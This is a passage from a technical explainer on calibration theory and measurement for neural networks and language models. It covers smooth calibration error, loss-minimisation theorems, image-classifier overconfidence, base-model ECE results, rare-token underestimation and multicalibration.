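The average loss therefore falls by

2 × average (y − v)η(v) − average η(v)².

The first average is at most the smooth error, and subtracting the second cannot increase the result. So no gentle correction can lower the loss by more than twice the smooth error, which proves the right-hand inequality.

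For the left-hand inequality, let η be the function that achieves the largest average, and let β be that average, which is the smooth error. With βη(v) as the adjustment, the loss falls by 2β² − β² × average η(v)², which is at least β² because η(v)² is at most 1. If a corrected forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end of the range brings it closer to the outcome and lowers the loss further.

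Neither inequality can be tightened in general. Dan, who forecasts 60 percent every day when it rains on 30 percent of days, has a smooth error of 0.3, and correcting him lowers his squared loss by 0.09, the square of that error. The forecaster who says 0.499 and 0.501 is near the other limit, with a gap of about 0.001, twice the smooth error. So a gap of 0.01 could occur with a smooth error as small as 0.005 or as large as 0.1.

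### The version for log loss

The theorem fails if we simply replace squared loss with log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case, in which the event happens 10 and 90 percent of the time. A model forecasts a probability of ε for the first kind and 1 − ε for the second. As ε shrinks towards zero, the smooth error approaches 0.05, but the log loss grows without limit because the model gives almost no probability to outcomes that happen one time in ten. The reduction in log loss from correcting the forecasts also grows without limit, so no fixed multiple of the smooth error can bound this gap.

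Applying corrections to logits solves this problem. For a yes/no event, log loss in terms of the logit t is

ln(1 + e^t) − yt.

Most networks compute a logit first and convert it to a probability at the last step, so this is also a natural place to correct them. A correction now adds a slowly varying shift δ(t) to the logit, with the shift limited to between −4 and 4. The smooth error has a matching version, which Błasiok and colleagues call the dual smooth calibration error. It is the largest average of (y − v)η(t), where η stays between −1 and 1 and changes by at most a quarter as much as t does. Writing D for this error, the theorem becomes

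2D² ≤ gap ≤ 4D.

The ordinary smooth error is never larger than D, so a small gap in log loss guarantees a small smooth error.

The proof is similar to the one for squared loss. The curve ln(1 + e^t) has slope v and curvature v(1 − v), which is at most 1/4. Shifting the logit by δ therefore lowers the loss by (y − v)δ minus a penalty between 0 and δ²/8. Every permitted shift is four times a permitted η, so the average fall is at most 4D. To show that some shift lowers the average loss by at least 2D², we can choose δ = 4Dη, where η is the permitted function that gives (y − v)η its largest average, D. The first term then averages 4D², and the penalty is at most 16D²/8 = 2D².

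In the overlap example, the best permitted correction sets the logit to 0 wherever it lies between −0.90 and 0.90, and makes it change twice as fast outside that range. The forecast becomes 0.5 for x between about −0.62 and 0.62, 0.75 at x = 1, and 0.98 at x = 2. The log loss falls from 0.424 to 0.382, so the gap is 0.042, a little over half of the excess loss. Removing the rest would require jumps, which gentle corrections don't allow.

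### Why extra layers help

We can write the correction in the overlap example as

κ(t) = 2 max(0, t − 0.90) − 2 max(0, −t − 0.90).

Each unit in a neural network typically applies a simple function, often max(0, ·), to a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, so one additional layer with two units can compute this correction exactly. A few extra layers can compute or closely approximate other gentle corrections. If such a correction would noticeably lower a network's loss, then a slightly deeper network would have a lower loss.

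Logistic regression cannot include the extra layer, because its logit must be a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the corrected logit bends at two points.

This suggests a reason why large neural networks are often well calibrated even though they are far from the true distribution. Developers want the lowest loss they can get, so a well-trained model should already include such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly assume that pretraining leaves base models nearly locally loss-optimal with respect to any change that is easy for the model to learn. They consider this assumption plausible because it is weak. The model doesn't have to be close to the best possible predictor, so long as no simple correction would lower its loss much.

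Extra layers show that a better network exists, but the assumption also requires training to find it, which it may not. The easy improvement must also carry over to new text. Older image classifiers were deep networks too, but many were overconfident because developers had trained them to fit small datasets almost perfectly.

### What is proved about training

Błasiok and colleagues prove that one idealised form of training produces calibrated models. It minimises

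average squared loss + λμ(f),

where μ(f) measures the complexity of model f and λ sets the price of complexity. For a neural network, μ could be the number of layers. The result requires that the family contain every gentle correction of each of its members, and that a correction increase μ by at most 1. Then the model that minimises the combined objective has a post-processing gap of at most λ, and a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

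The proof is by contradiction. If a correction lowered the minimiser's loss by more than λ, the corrected model would also belong to the family, with a complexity penalty at most λ higher, so its combined objective would be lower than the minimiser's. With λ = 0.01, for example, the smooth error is at most 0.1.

A related procedure resembles how developers choose the size of a network. It trains the best model of some size, then the best model with room for one more correction. If the larger model lowers the squared loss by less than a threshold α, the procedure keeps the smaller one. Otherwise, it increases the size and repeats. The loss starts no higher than 1 and falls by at least α each time, so there are at most 1/α increases. The final model has a smooth calibration error of at most √α, because if the error were larger, the next size would have lowered the loss by at least α.

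Both proofs assume that training finds the best model of a given size, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. They also assume that training minimises the loss over the whole distribution, not just over a sample.

*L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) removes the second assumption for a standard penalty, the squared size of the fitted function. It bounds the smooth calibration error on new data by three terms. One depends on λ and how far from the optimum training stopped, another depends on how complex the model family is, and the last shrinks as the number of examples grows.

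Fujisawa and Futami also tested whether common families contain the corrections of their members. They studied kernel methods, which forecast by combining the outcomes of similar training examples. With the Laplace kernel, a popular measure of similarity, the condition held when the input was a single number but generally failed when the input had several features. With the Gaussian kernel, another popular measure, it failed even for a single number. Without the condition, they could still prove a bound on the error, but it shrinks more slowly as training examples are added. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million examples is about 0.03 instead of 0.001.

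In one experiment, a very strong penalty produced a model that, like Ada, forecast the event's overall frequency in every case, so its calibration error was close to zero.

Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's numbers to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that this process removes miscalibration by itself. In a deep enough network, a simple update may be enough to gently correct the function the network computes, and if that update would lower the loss, gradient descent should have made it by the end of training. They call the conjecture informal and speculative. They also mention a common hypothesis that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus some hidden complexity penalty. If this is true, and gentle corrections add little to the penalty, their theorem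 on penalised training would apply. Nobody has identified the penalty, so we don't know whether these conditions hold.

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a result closer to the conjecture for two-layer networks. The derivative of log loss with respect to the logit is v − y, the forecast error that the critic η is chosen to correlate with. Training that makes this derivative small, in a suitable sense, therefore makes the smooth error on the training data small. They combine this with a bound on the difference between the smooth error on training data and on new data, and derive how many examples and training steps are enough to make the error small on new data.

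However, their conditions for two-layer networks guarantee both a small smooth error and a low rate of wrong classifications. A low rate of wrong classifications is possible only if the input nearly determines the label. A text often has several plausible next tokens, so this guarantee doesn't extend to language models, even if we ignore that they have more than two layers.

Błasiok and colleagues point out that a proof for real networks would also have to specify the network's design and size, the details of gradient descent, and what counts as natural data. Existing proofs show that a model with a small post-processing gap is nearly calibrated, and vice versa. They don't show that training large networks produces a small gap, though that assumption is plausible.

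### From yes/no labels to a vocabulary

The theorems of Błasiok and colleagues cover yes/no labels, but a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens. They expect their results to generalise but leave the proof to later work. Nakkiran and colleagues have since proved a similar equivalence for many outcomes, including whole answers grouped by meaning.

The yes/no version already applies to any single token. If a model gives "milk" a probability of v, we can change v to κ(v) and multiply the probabilities of all other tokens by (1 − κ(v))/(1 − v) to keep the total at one. This leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, so the model's full log loss changes by exactly as much as its log loss on the question "milk or not?". If the forecasts for "milk" have a dual smooth error of 0.05, some correction of this kind lowers the average loss by at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005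 nats per token.

This improves on the cap in the previous section, which required the whole excess loss to be at most 0.005 nats. Here the model can be any distance from the true distribution, as long as no correction lowers its loss by more than 0.005 nats. But the guarantee covers only smooth error, which is more lenient.

The difference is large for the biggest Delphi model, whose excess loss gave a cap of more than 0.5. The corrections that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried would lower that model's loss by at most about 0.007 nats per token. If no permitted correction did better, the smooth error for any one token would be at most about 0.06.

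The argument for "milk" does not cover the usual test of next-token calibration, which pools every token that received a given probability, such as 0.3. Correcting them all at once changes several probabilities in the same forecast, and the forecast must still sum to one. The gain is then no longer the sum of separate yes/no gains, so analyzing this test requires the theory for many outcomes.

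## Training loss, loss on new text, and the measured calibration of base models

A model is calibrated on new text only if it is locally loss-optimal there, but training lowers the loss on the training corpus. Błasiok and colleagues expect trained networks to be nearly locally loss-optimal on their training data, but this carries over to new data only if the training loss and the loss on new data stay close. The two drifted far apart in the image classifiers of the 2010s.

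### How image classifiers became overconfident

An image classifier gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared the confidence of many networks with their accuracy. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, giving more weight to fuller bins. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.9 percentage points. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points.

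Guo and colleagues start their explanation with a network that already labels nearly every training image correctly. It can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the network is right on every training image and on nine out of ten new ones. If it has the same confidence on every image, its losses in nats are as follows.

| Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images |
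|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 99 percent | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.001 | 0.692 |

Training moves the network from the first row of the table toward the last, but the network is calibrated on new images only in the first row. The first two losses on new images are the same as Ben's and Cleo's.

In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs on CIFAR-100, the loss on new images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. They also found that ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider and as penalties on large parameters became weaker, but they did not claim to have proved what caused the miscalibration.

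Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested the effect of repetition more directly. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks, using a pool of five million synthetic images. Some networks were trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, while others were trained on a million different images once each. With repeated images, ECE was below 5 points on both training and new images for roughly the first 1,000 batches. It then fell to zero on the training images, while on new images it climbed towards the error rate. ECE on new images must reach the error rate if training continues for long enough, because a network that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate. With fresh images, ECE on new images stayed at about 5 points or less, even while the network still made many mistakes.

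In experiments by Carrell and colleagues, the gap in ECE between training and new images was never larger than the gap in error rate. They present this as an empirical pattern that can have exceptions. It suggests that a network that classifies poorly can still be well calibrated if it does about as well on new data as on its training data.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, removed most of the overconfidence. It divides all of a network's logits by one number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the forecasts less extreme. For Cleo, T = 2.09 turns 99 percent into 90 and 1 percent into 10, which fully corrects her overconfidence. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

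T has to be fitted on examples that the network did not train on. If the network labels every training image correctly, the loss on those images is lowest at the smallest possible T, which would make the overconfidence worse. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Adjusting this one number was nearly enough because the network was overconfident in much the same way across its predictions.

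Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, did worse. It replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all 100 logits plus a constant, which requires fitting 10,100 numbers. With only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on, the correction overfitted those images, much as the network had overfitted its training images, so the ECE rose to 25.5 points.

Later image classifiers were often better calibrated without any correction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared networks before and after temperature scaling, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between them. In language models, people more often use the temperature to change how a model writes than to correct its forecasts.

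### Why one pass over a large corpus helps

If developers train on each document only once, every batch is new text when the model reaches it, so the loss measured before the model updates on that batch is a fair estimate of the loss on new text. On average, each update also follows the slope of the expected loss over the whole training distribution. The corpus is too large for the model to memorise most of it, and many next tokens are unpredictable, so the model never reaches the stage where it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident.

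A small experiment fits this account. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained language models on text generated from an artificial grammar, and their ECE on test data fell during pretraining. By contrast, test ECE eventually rose in Carrell and colleagues' networks trained on repeated images.

Duplicated documents weaken the account. If the same licence agreement appears on 10,000 websites, a model sees it 10,000 times in one pass over the corpus. The model's high confidence in the wording is still correct if new text contains the agreement equally often, but it becomes overconfidence when someone writes a clause that opens the same way and then continues differently. Carrell and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen, but they are only indirect evidence about language models because they concern images.

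Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Its conditions are closer to those that made image classifiers overconfident, especially if it runs for several passes over the data. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that openly released models became overconfident on multiple-choice exam questions after instruction tuning, whichever dataset their developers had used. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct token slightly below 100 percent, reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy. However, the tuning data also differed from the exam questions, so repetition may not have caused the overconfidence.

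### Next-token measurements

People who claim that base models are calibrated often cite two older papers. Desai and Durrett (2020) studied BERT and RoBERTa, earlier language models they fine-tuned to classify text, so their results are not about next-token prediction. Kadavath and others at Anthropic (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

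More recently, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested openly released base models on 96 web texts collected in August 2026. They used recent text so the models were less likely to have trained on it. For each model, they compared the probability it gave its top-ranked token with how often that token came next, using about 90,000 predictions grouped into 15 bins.

| Model family | Models tested | Parameters | ECE, in percentage points |
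|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.6 to 30 billion | 0.6 to 0.9 |

All 23 models were better calibrated than the five-layer image classifier. The Pythia models were trained on a corpus that still contained duplicates, so the duplicates did not ruin calibration on average.

Larger models were better calibrated up to a point. The ECE of the largest Qwen2.5 model was clearly lower than that of the smallest, by 0.8 points. The 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions differed by less than 0.1 points, which is within the range of chance.

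Recalibration also lowered the loss less in larger models. A correction with separate adjustments for every token in the vocabulary lowered the loss by 0.33 percent for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but by only about 0.02 percent for the largest Qwen2.5 model. As with matrix scaling, a flexible correction could make predictions worse. An early version that used a small neural network raised one Pythia model's loss on unseen text by about 20 percent.

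### Which parts of the loss improve with scale

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss in a way that separates the ranking of tokens from the probabilities given to them. At each position, they count how many tokens the model rates above the one that actually came next. The count e is 0 if the actual token was the model's first choice. Let p(e) be the share of positions with count e, and Q(e) the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual token at those positions. Let C be the sum of the Q(e), and let q(e) = Q(e)/C. Then

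log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q) − ln C.

The error-entropy, H(p), is low when the actual token nearly always has the same rank, which in a good model is the top. The second term, self-alignment, compares how often each rank occurs with the probability the model typically gives it. A higher value of the confidence term, ln C, lowers the loss.

Suppose the actual token is the model's first choice at 70 percent of positions, with a typical probability of 0.6, and its second choice at the rest, with a typical probability of 0.2. The log loss is then 0.840 nats, of which 0.611 comes from error-entropy, 0.006 from self-alignment and 0.223 from the confidence term.

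Yan and colleagues computed these terms for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families, spanning five orders of magnitude in size. Only error-entropy fell steadily with size, roughly as a power law. Across all the models, a power law explained 72 to 90 percent of the variation in error-entropy, depending on the dataset, but at most 5 percent of the variation in confidence. Self-alignment tended to get slightly worse as models grew. Error-entropy made up 80 to 90 percent of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones.

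This suggests that larger models have a lower loss mainly because they rank the actual token higher. Temperature scaling can't produce that improvement because it doesn't change the ranking. The result is consistent with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that recalibration gains little.

However, neither of the other two terms measures calibration directly. Suppose a forecaster gives two options probabilities of 90 and 10 percent half the time, and 60 and 40 percent the other half. Even if these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the self-alignment term is still about 0.003 nats, because it averages over cases with different forecasts.

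### Rare tokens

A low ECE is weak evidence that a model is calibrated on rare tokens. With 15 bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 6.7 percent, so a model could give a token a tenth of its true probability of one in a million without visibly changing the ECE. *Full-ECE* (2024) points out that no test set contains every token often enough to check each one separately. It proposes pooling the probabilities of all tokens by value, which provides enough data but can still hide errors on rare tokens.

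*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. The slope of the log loss with respect to a token's logit equals the forecast error, so a rare token's logit gets a tiny downward push at most training steps and a large upward push when the token appears. Plain gradient descent adds these pushes, and they balance when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency.

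Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each push by the typical size of recent slopes for the same parameter. This size is largest just after the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. It then decays until the token appears again, so the downward pushes are divided by smaller and smaller numbers. The token's predicted probability therefore settles below its true frequency, and a smaller learning rate doesn't fix this.

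Let κ be the average number of steps between appearances, divided by the number of steps over which the optimiser averages. For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar proves that when appearances are far apart, the learned probability is approximately the true frequency times

κ / [2(e^(κ/2) − 1)].

This is 77 percent of the true frequency for κ = 1, 22 percent for κ = 5, and 3 percent for κ = 10. In simulations with random appearances, the shortfall at high κ was even larger.

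Kar also trained a small language model on data from a known artificial process. When the averaging period was 20 steps, the model's probabilities for tokens expected in fewer than one batch in 20 were typically about a fifteenth of the true frequencies. With a period of 1,000 steps, the shortfall was about 6 percent, too small to distinguish from the effect of incomplete training.

In these cases, adding a constant to each rare token's logit would lower the loss even on the training data. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models. With 4 million tokens per batch and a 20-step period, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, as in some fine-tuning, the threshold is about one in 82,000. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted their corrections on at most 140 texts, in which most very rare tokens never appear, so the corrections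 could easily miss the problem.

### Multiple-choice questions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They treated the probability of each answer letter as a forecast, including the letters the model didn't choose, and sorted the forecasts into ten bins. The table also gives the ECE of each model's instruction-tuned version on the same prompts.

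| Model | Accuracy of base model | ECE of base model | ECE after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 6.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 10.3 | 22.3 |

The base models were fairly well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions, though less so than on next tokens in web text. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, because the multiple-choice figures cover all four options and the web-text figures cover only the top token. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. The smaller Gemma model got half the questions wrong but had a lower ECE than the larger one. Instruction tuning made all six models more accurate and worse calibrated, as OpenAI had also found with GPT-4's post-training.

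The result also depends on the form of the question. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the base models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct, the ECE ranged from 2.1 points for the smaller Gemma model to 19.1 for the smaller Llama model. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) likewise reports that multiple-choice probabilities were well calibrated for most models, but in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, higher confidence went with lower accuracy.

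Base models can be much worse calibrated on other tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) asked models to name, in free text, the purpose of each of 500 requests to a voice assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 (8B) had an ECE of 39.6 points, six times its figure on the exam questions, and two Qwen2.5 base models had 22.0 and 17.3. Instruction tuning improved calibration for these three models and worsened it for the other five tested. Because the models wrote a whole label instead of a single letter, their confidence scores also depended on how they worded their answers.

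## Calibration within groups that a smaller network can pick out

The calibration errors measured on base models are averages over many kinds of text or question, and an average can hide large errors. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question and always gives its answer a 0.7 chance of being right. If it is right on 90 percent of the first kind and 50 percent of the second, it is right 70 percent of the time overall. It is then perfectly calibrated over all the questions together, even though its forecast is 0.2 too low for the first kind and 0.2 too high for the second.

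Post-processing can't help, because the forecast is always 0.7. Someone who could tell the two kinds of question apart could forecast 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other, which would lower the log loss from 0.611 to 0.509 nats.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a similar case in Qwen3-8B's answers to computer-security questions. They used a separate predictor, already corrected topic by topic, to estimate each answer's chance of being right. Among answers rated at 70 to 80 percent, the average forecast was 76.1 percent, and 74.7 percent were right. They then split these answers by whether the reasoning that the model had written beforehand considered several plausible answers. The average forecast was about 76 percent in both groups, but only 50.0 percent of the answers were right when the reasoning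 considered several, compared with 90.6 percent of the others.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, tested LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, on exam questions from the 57 subjects of MMLU. The model's calibration error was lower on all the questions together than on most individual subjects. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in some subjects cancelling underconfidence in others.

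Small samples exaggerate this pattern. If a subject has 100 questions sorted into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically have an ECE of about 10 percentage points by chance. But Li and her co-authors found the same pattern on a larger dataset. They also trained a model that reads 20 questions from a mixture of subjects, without the answers, and predicts how to adjust the confidences for that mixture. For Google's PaLM 2, this cut the calibration error on new mixtures by 16 percent compared with temperature scaling, which applies the same adjustment to every mixture. So at least some of the errors on particular subjects must be real, not due to chance.

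Rare groups are even easier to miss. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and a model answers these questions with 90 percent confidence but gets only 30 percent right. This adds at most 0.06 points to its overall ECE. The best-calibrated base models in the web-text tests had an ECE of about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the increase.

### Multicalibration and auditors

Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be calibrated within many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness. The paper describes a lender that forecasts whether people will repay a mortgage. In one community, most people are poor and unlikely to repay. The lender could give everyone there the same low probability and put its effort into telling borrowers apart elsewhere, where it could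 make more profit. The forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but its creditworthy members would not get loans.

We can't require the forecasts to be right on average for every set of people, because one such set contains exactly those who will repay, and only a perfect forecaster could meet that requirement. Suppose that when the loans fall due, someone finds a set of borrowers who repaid more often than the lender forecast. The lender may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors count this as the lender's error only if some function in a given class could have picked out the set from the data available beforehand.

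We can express this with auditors. An auditor c is a function that takes an input x and the model's forecast v, and returns a number between −1 and 1. A model is multicalibrated for a class of auditors, with error γ, if every auditor in the class satisfies

|average of c(x, v) × (y − v)| ≤ γ,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. An auditor that returns 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others tests whether the forecasts on medical questions are too high or too low on average. An auditor that returns 1 only for medical questions with a forecast near 0.7 tests calibration at that forecast within the group. Auditors that depend only on v test ordinary calibration, as the critic η did in the definition of the smooth calibration error.

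The requirement becomes stricter as the class of auditors grows. If the class contains only auditors that ignore x, the model that always forecasts 0.7 passes, but if it contains an auditor for each individual input, only the true probabilities pass.

### How a violation leads to a lower loss

Let β be the average of c(x, v) × (y − v) for some auditor. We can correct the model by replacing each forecast v with

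v + β × c(x, v),

moving the result to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. The squared loss then falls by at least β². The proof is the same expansion of a square that we used for the post-processing gap, except that the correction can now depend on the input as well as the forecast.

Let c be 1 on the first kind of question and −1 on the second. Then y − v averages 0.2 on the first kind and −0.2 on the second, so β = 0.2. The correction changes the forecasts to 0.9 and 0.5, which are the true rates. The squared loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a drop of β².

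The logit correction for log loss also applies here. Adding 4β × c to the logit lowers the log loss by at least 2β². In the example, this shifts the logits up or down by 0.8 and changes the forecasts to about 0.84 and 0.51. The log loss falls by 0.094 nats, which is more than the guaranteed 0.08 and less than the 0.102 from forecasting the true rates.

Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors turn this into an algorithm that searches for a group and a forecast value where the forecasts are biased, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more violations. With the correction above, fixing a violation larger than γ lowers the squared loss by more than γ². The loss can't fall below zero, so for γ = 0.1 there can be at most 100 corrections. The process improves accuracy as well as calibration, so multicalibration doesn't conflict with a low loss if the model may grow with each correction.

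### The theorem about large networks

The algorithm is an extra step after training. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, asked whether minimising the loss could make a model multicalibrated without this step. Logistic regression shows that minimising the loss can fail to do so when the model family is too limited. Their theorem covers neural networks whose predictions may be far from the true probabilities.

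They measure a network's size by its number of units, called nodes. Choose an auditor size k and a small number α. Then for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, the following holds. If a network with n nodes has an expected squared loss within ε of the lowest possible for that size, then it is multicalibrated for every auditor that a network with k nodes can compute, with error at most

√(α + ε).

The proof again relies on the fact that a larger network can contain a smaller one together with its correction. Suppose that f is a network with n nodes, and that an auditor with k nodes finds a violation of size β. We can build the corrected model by joining the two networks and adding two nodes to keep the forecast between 0 and 1. The result has n + k + 2 nodes, and its loss is lower than f's by at least β². Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss that any network with n nodes can reach. The corrected model's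 loss can't be below OPT(n + k + 2), so

β² ≤ loss of f − OPT(n + k + 2) ≤ ε + OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2).

The result is that β² ≤ α + ε if adding k + 2 nodes lowers the best achievable loss by at most α. The exceptional sizes are those where adding k + 2 nodes lowers it by more than α.

To count the exceptional sizes, let k = 1000 and α = 0.01, and start with the sequence of sizes 0, 1,002, 2,004 and so on. The best loss never rises along this sequence. It starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so it can drop by more than 0.01 at most 100 times. There are 1,002 such sequences, one for each starting size from 0 to 1,001, and together they cover every size, so at most 100,200 sizes are exceptional. A size chosen at random between 1 and 10 million would therefore have at most about a 1 percent chance of being exceptional.

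Błasiok and colleagues proved, up to a constant factor, that there really are this many exceptional sizes in a simpler family, where a model of size n may read only n bits of the input. They couldn't show the same for networks. For example, suppose the event happens when most of nine fair coins land heads. A forecaster who sees eight coins can state the exact probability given those eight. But an auditor that returns 1 if the ninth coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails finds a violation of 0.137. When α = 0.01, this is larger than √α = 0.1, so every size below nine is exceptional.

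As with ordinary calibration, a penalty on size gives a guarantee without exceptions. If training minimises the squared loss plus αn/(k + 2) over networks of any size n, the resulting network is multicalibrated with the same error bound of √(α + ε). With the numbers above, the penalty is about 0.00001 per node.

The theorem also holds for log loss, with at most (k + 1) × ln 2/α exceptional sizes and an error of at most √((α + ε)/2). For k = 1000, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, these bounds are about 69,400 sizes and an error of 0.074. The error bound for squared loss is √0.011, or about 0.105.

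### Rare topics in a corpus

An error of 0.105 is an average over all the data, so the bias within any one group can be larger. If an auditor returns 1 inside a group and 0 elsewhere, the average in the definition equals the group's share of the data times the bias within the group. The bound on that bias is therefore 0.105 divided by the group's share.

We can get a better bound for groups by changing the correction. The proof moves the forecasts by β, which is much smaller than the bias when the group is small. If we instead move the forecasts inside the group by the full bias b, the squared loss falls by at least the group's share times b². The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it gives

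b ≤ √((α + ε)/share).

| Group's share of the data | Bound on bias from the theorem | Bound with the better correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 10% | none | 0.33 |
| 1% | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives a number above 1, which rules nothing out because the bias can't exceed 1. So for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data, the model could satisfy the bound and still give 99 percent confidence to things that almost never happen.

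The exceptional sizes, where a few more nodes lower the best achievable loss a lot, may not matter much in practice. The loss of trained language models falls smoothly with size, as in the formula fitted to Chinchilla. If the best achievable loss does too, α is close to zero for large networks, and the guarantee depends mostly on ε, the gap in loss between the trained network and the best one of its size. With α = 0 and ε = 0.001, the better bound for a group with a 1 percent share is 0.32. Nobody knows ε for a real language model, because nobody knows the lowest loss that a network of its size could reach.

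Most topics make up far less than 1 percent of a training corpus. Suppose a topic accounts for one token in a million, and the model's forecasts on that topic are off by 0.3 for some yes/no question about the next token. Correcting them is guaranteed to lower the log loss by only 2 × 0.000001 × 0.3², or about 0.0000002 nats per token. A training run could fall short of the optimum by thousands of times this amount without anyone noticing. The tests on 90,000 tokens of recent web text would probably contain no text on the topic.

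Even without a guarantee, forecasts on rare topics can be good. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a topic that makes up one token in a million still has ten million tokens. Training on each of them pushes the model towards better forecasts on the topic, and a large network may have room to make the correction without doing worse elsewhere. Small networks are more likely to forecast rare topics badly, because they have to use their limited capacity where it lowers the loss most.

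### Labels set by a secret key

A model can be calibrated on every group that anyone could find and still be far from the truth. Suppose a quiz has numbered yes/no questions, and the quizmaster decides each answer by encrypting the question's number with a secret 128-bit key and taking the first bit of the result. Each answer is fixed, and anyone with the key can compute it. Without the key, no feasible computation can predict the answers noticeably better than a coin flip, assuming the cipher is secure.

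A model that always forecasts 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 nats on this quiz, while someone with the key would have a loss of zero. But no auditor we could feasibly build without the key will find a calibration violation. If an auditor's output were noticeably correlated with the forecast error, we could use it to guess the answers better than chance, which would break the cipher. Similarly, a model without the key to encrypted messages in a corpus can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the possible characters.

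This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every auditor with k nodes, including one with the key built into its weights. If k is large enough to compute the cipher, that auditor returns 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, and it finds a violation of 0.5. A network with a few more nodes could also contain the key and have a loss of zero, although no feasible training procedure would find it. The model that always forecasts 0.5 is therefore far from the best network of that size, with ε = 0.25, so the theorem permits an error of at least 0.5.

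Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved more generally that learning a multicalibrated model for a class of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the class predicts noticeably better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case time to learn such a model must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A class with one group for each 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ groups.

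*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated model. It also cites a recent result that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed for learning grows as the inverse cube of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many examples.

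### From the best network to a trained one

Neither the theorem nor the proofs about penalised training show that gradient descent finds a network close to the best of its size. The quiz is an extreme case, but training could also miss corrections that are much easier to compute than a cipher.

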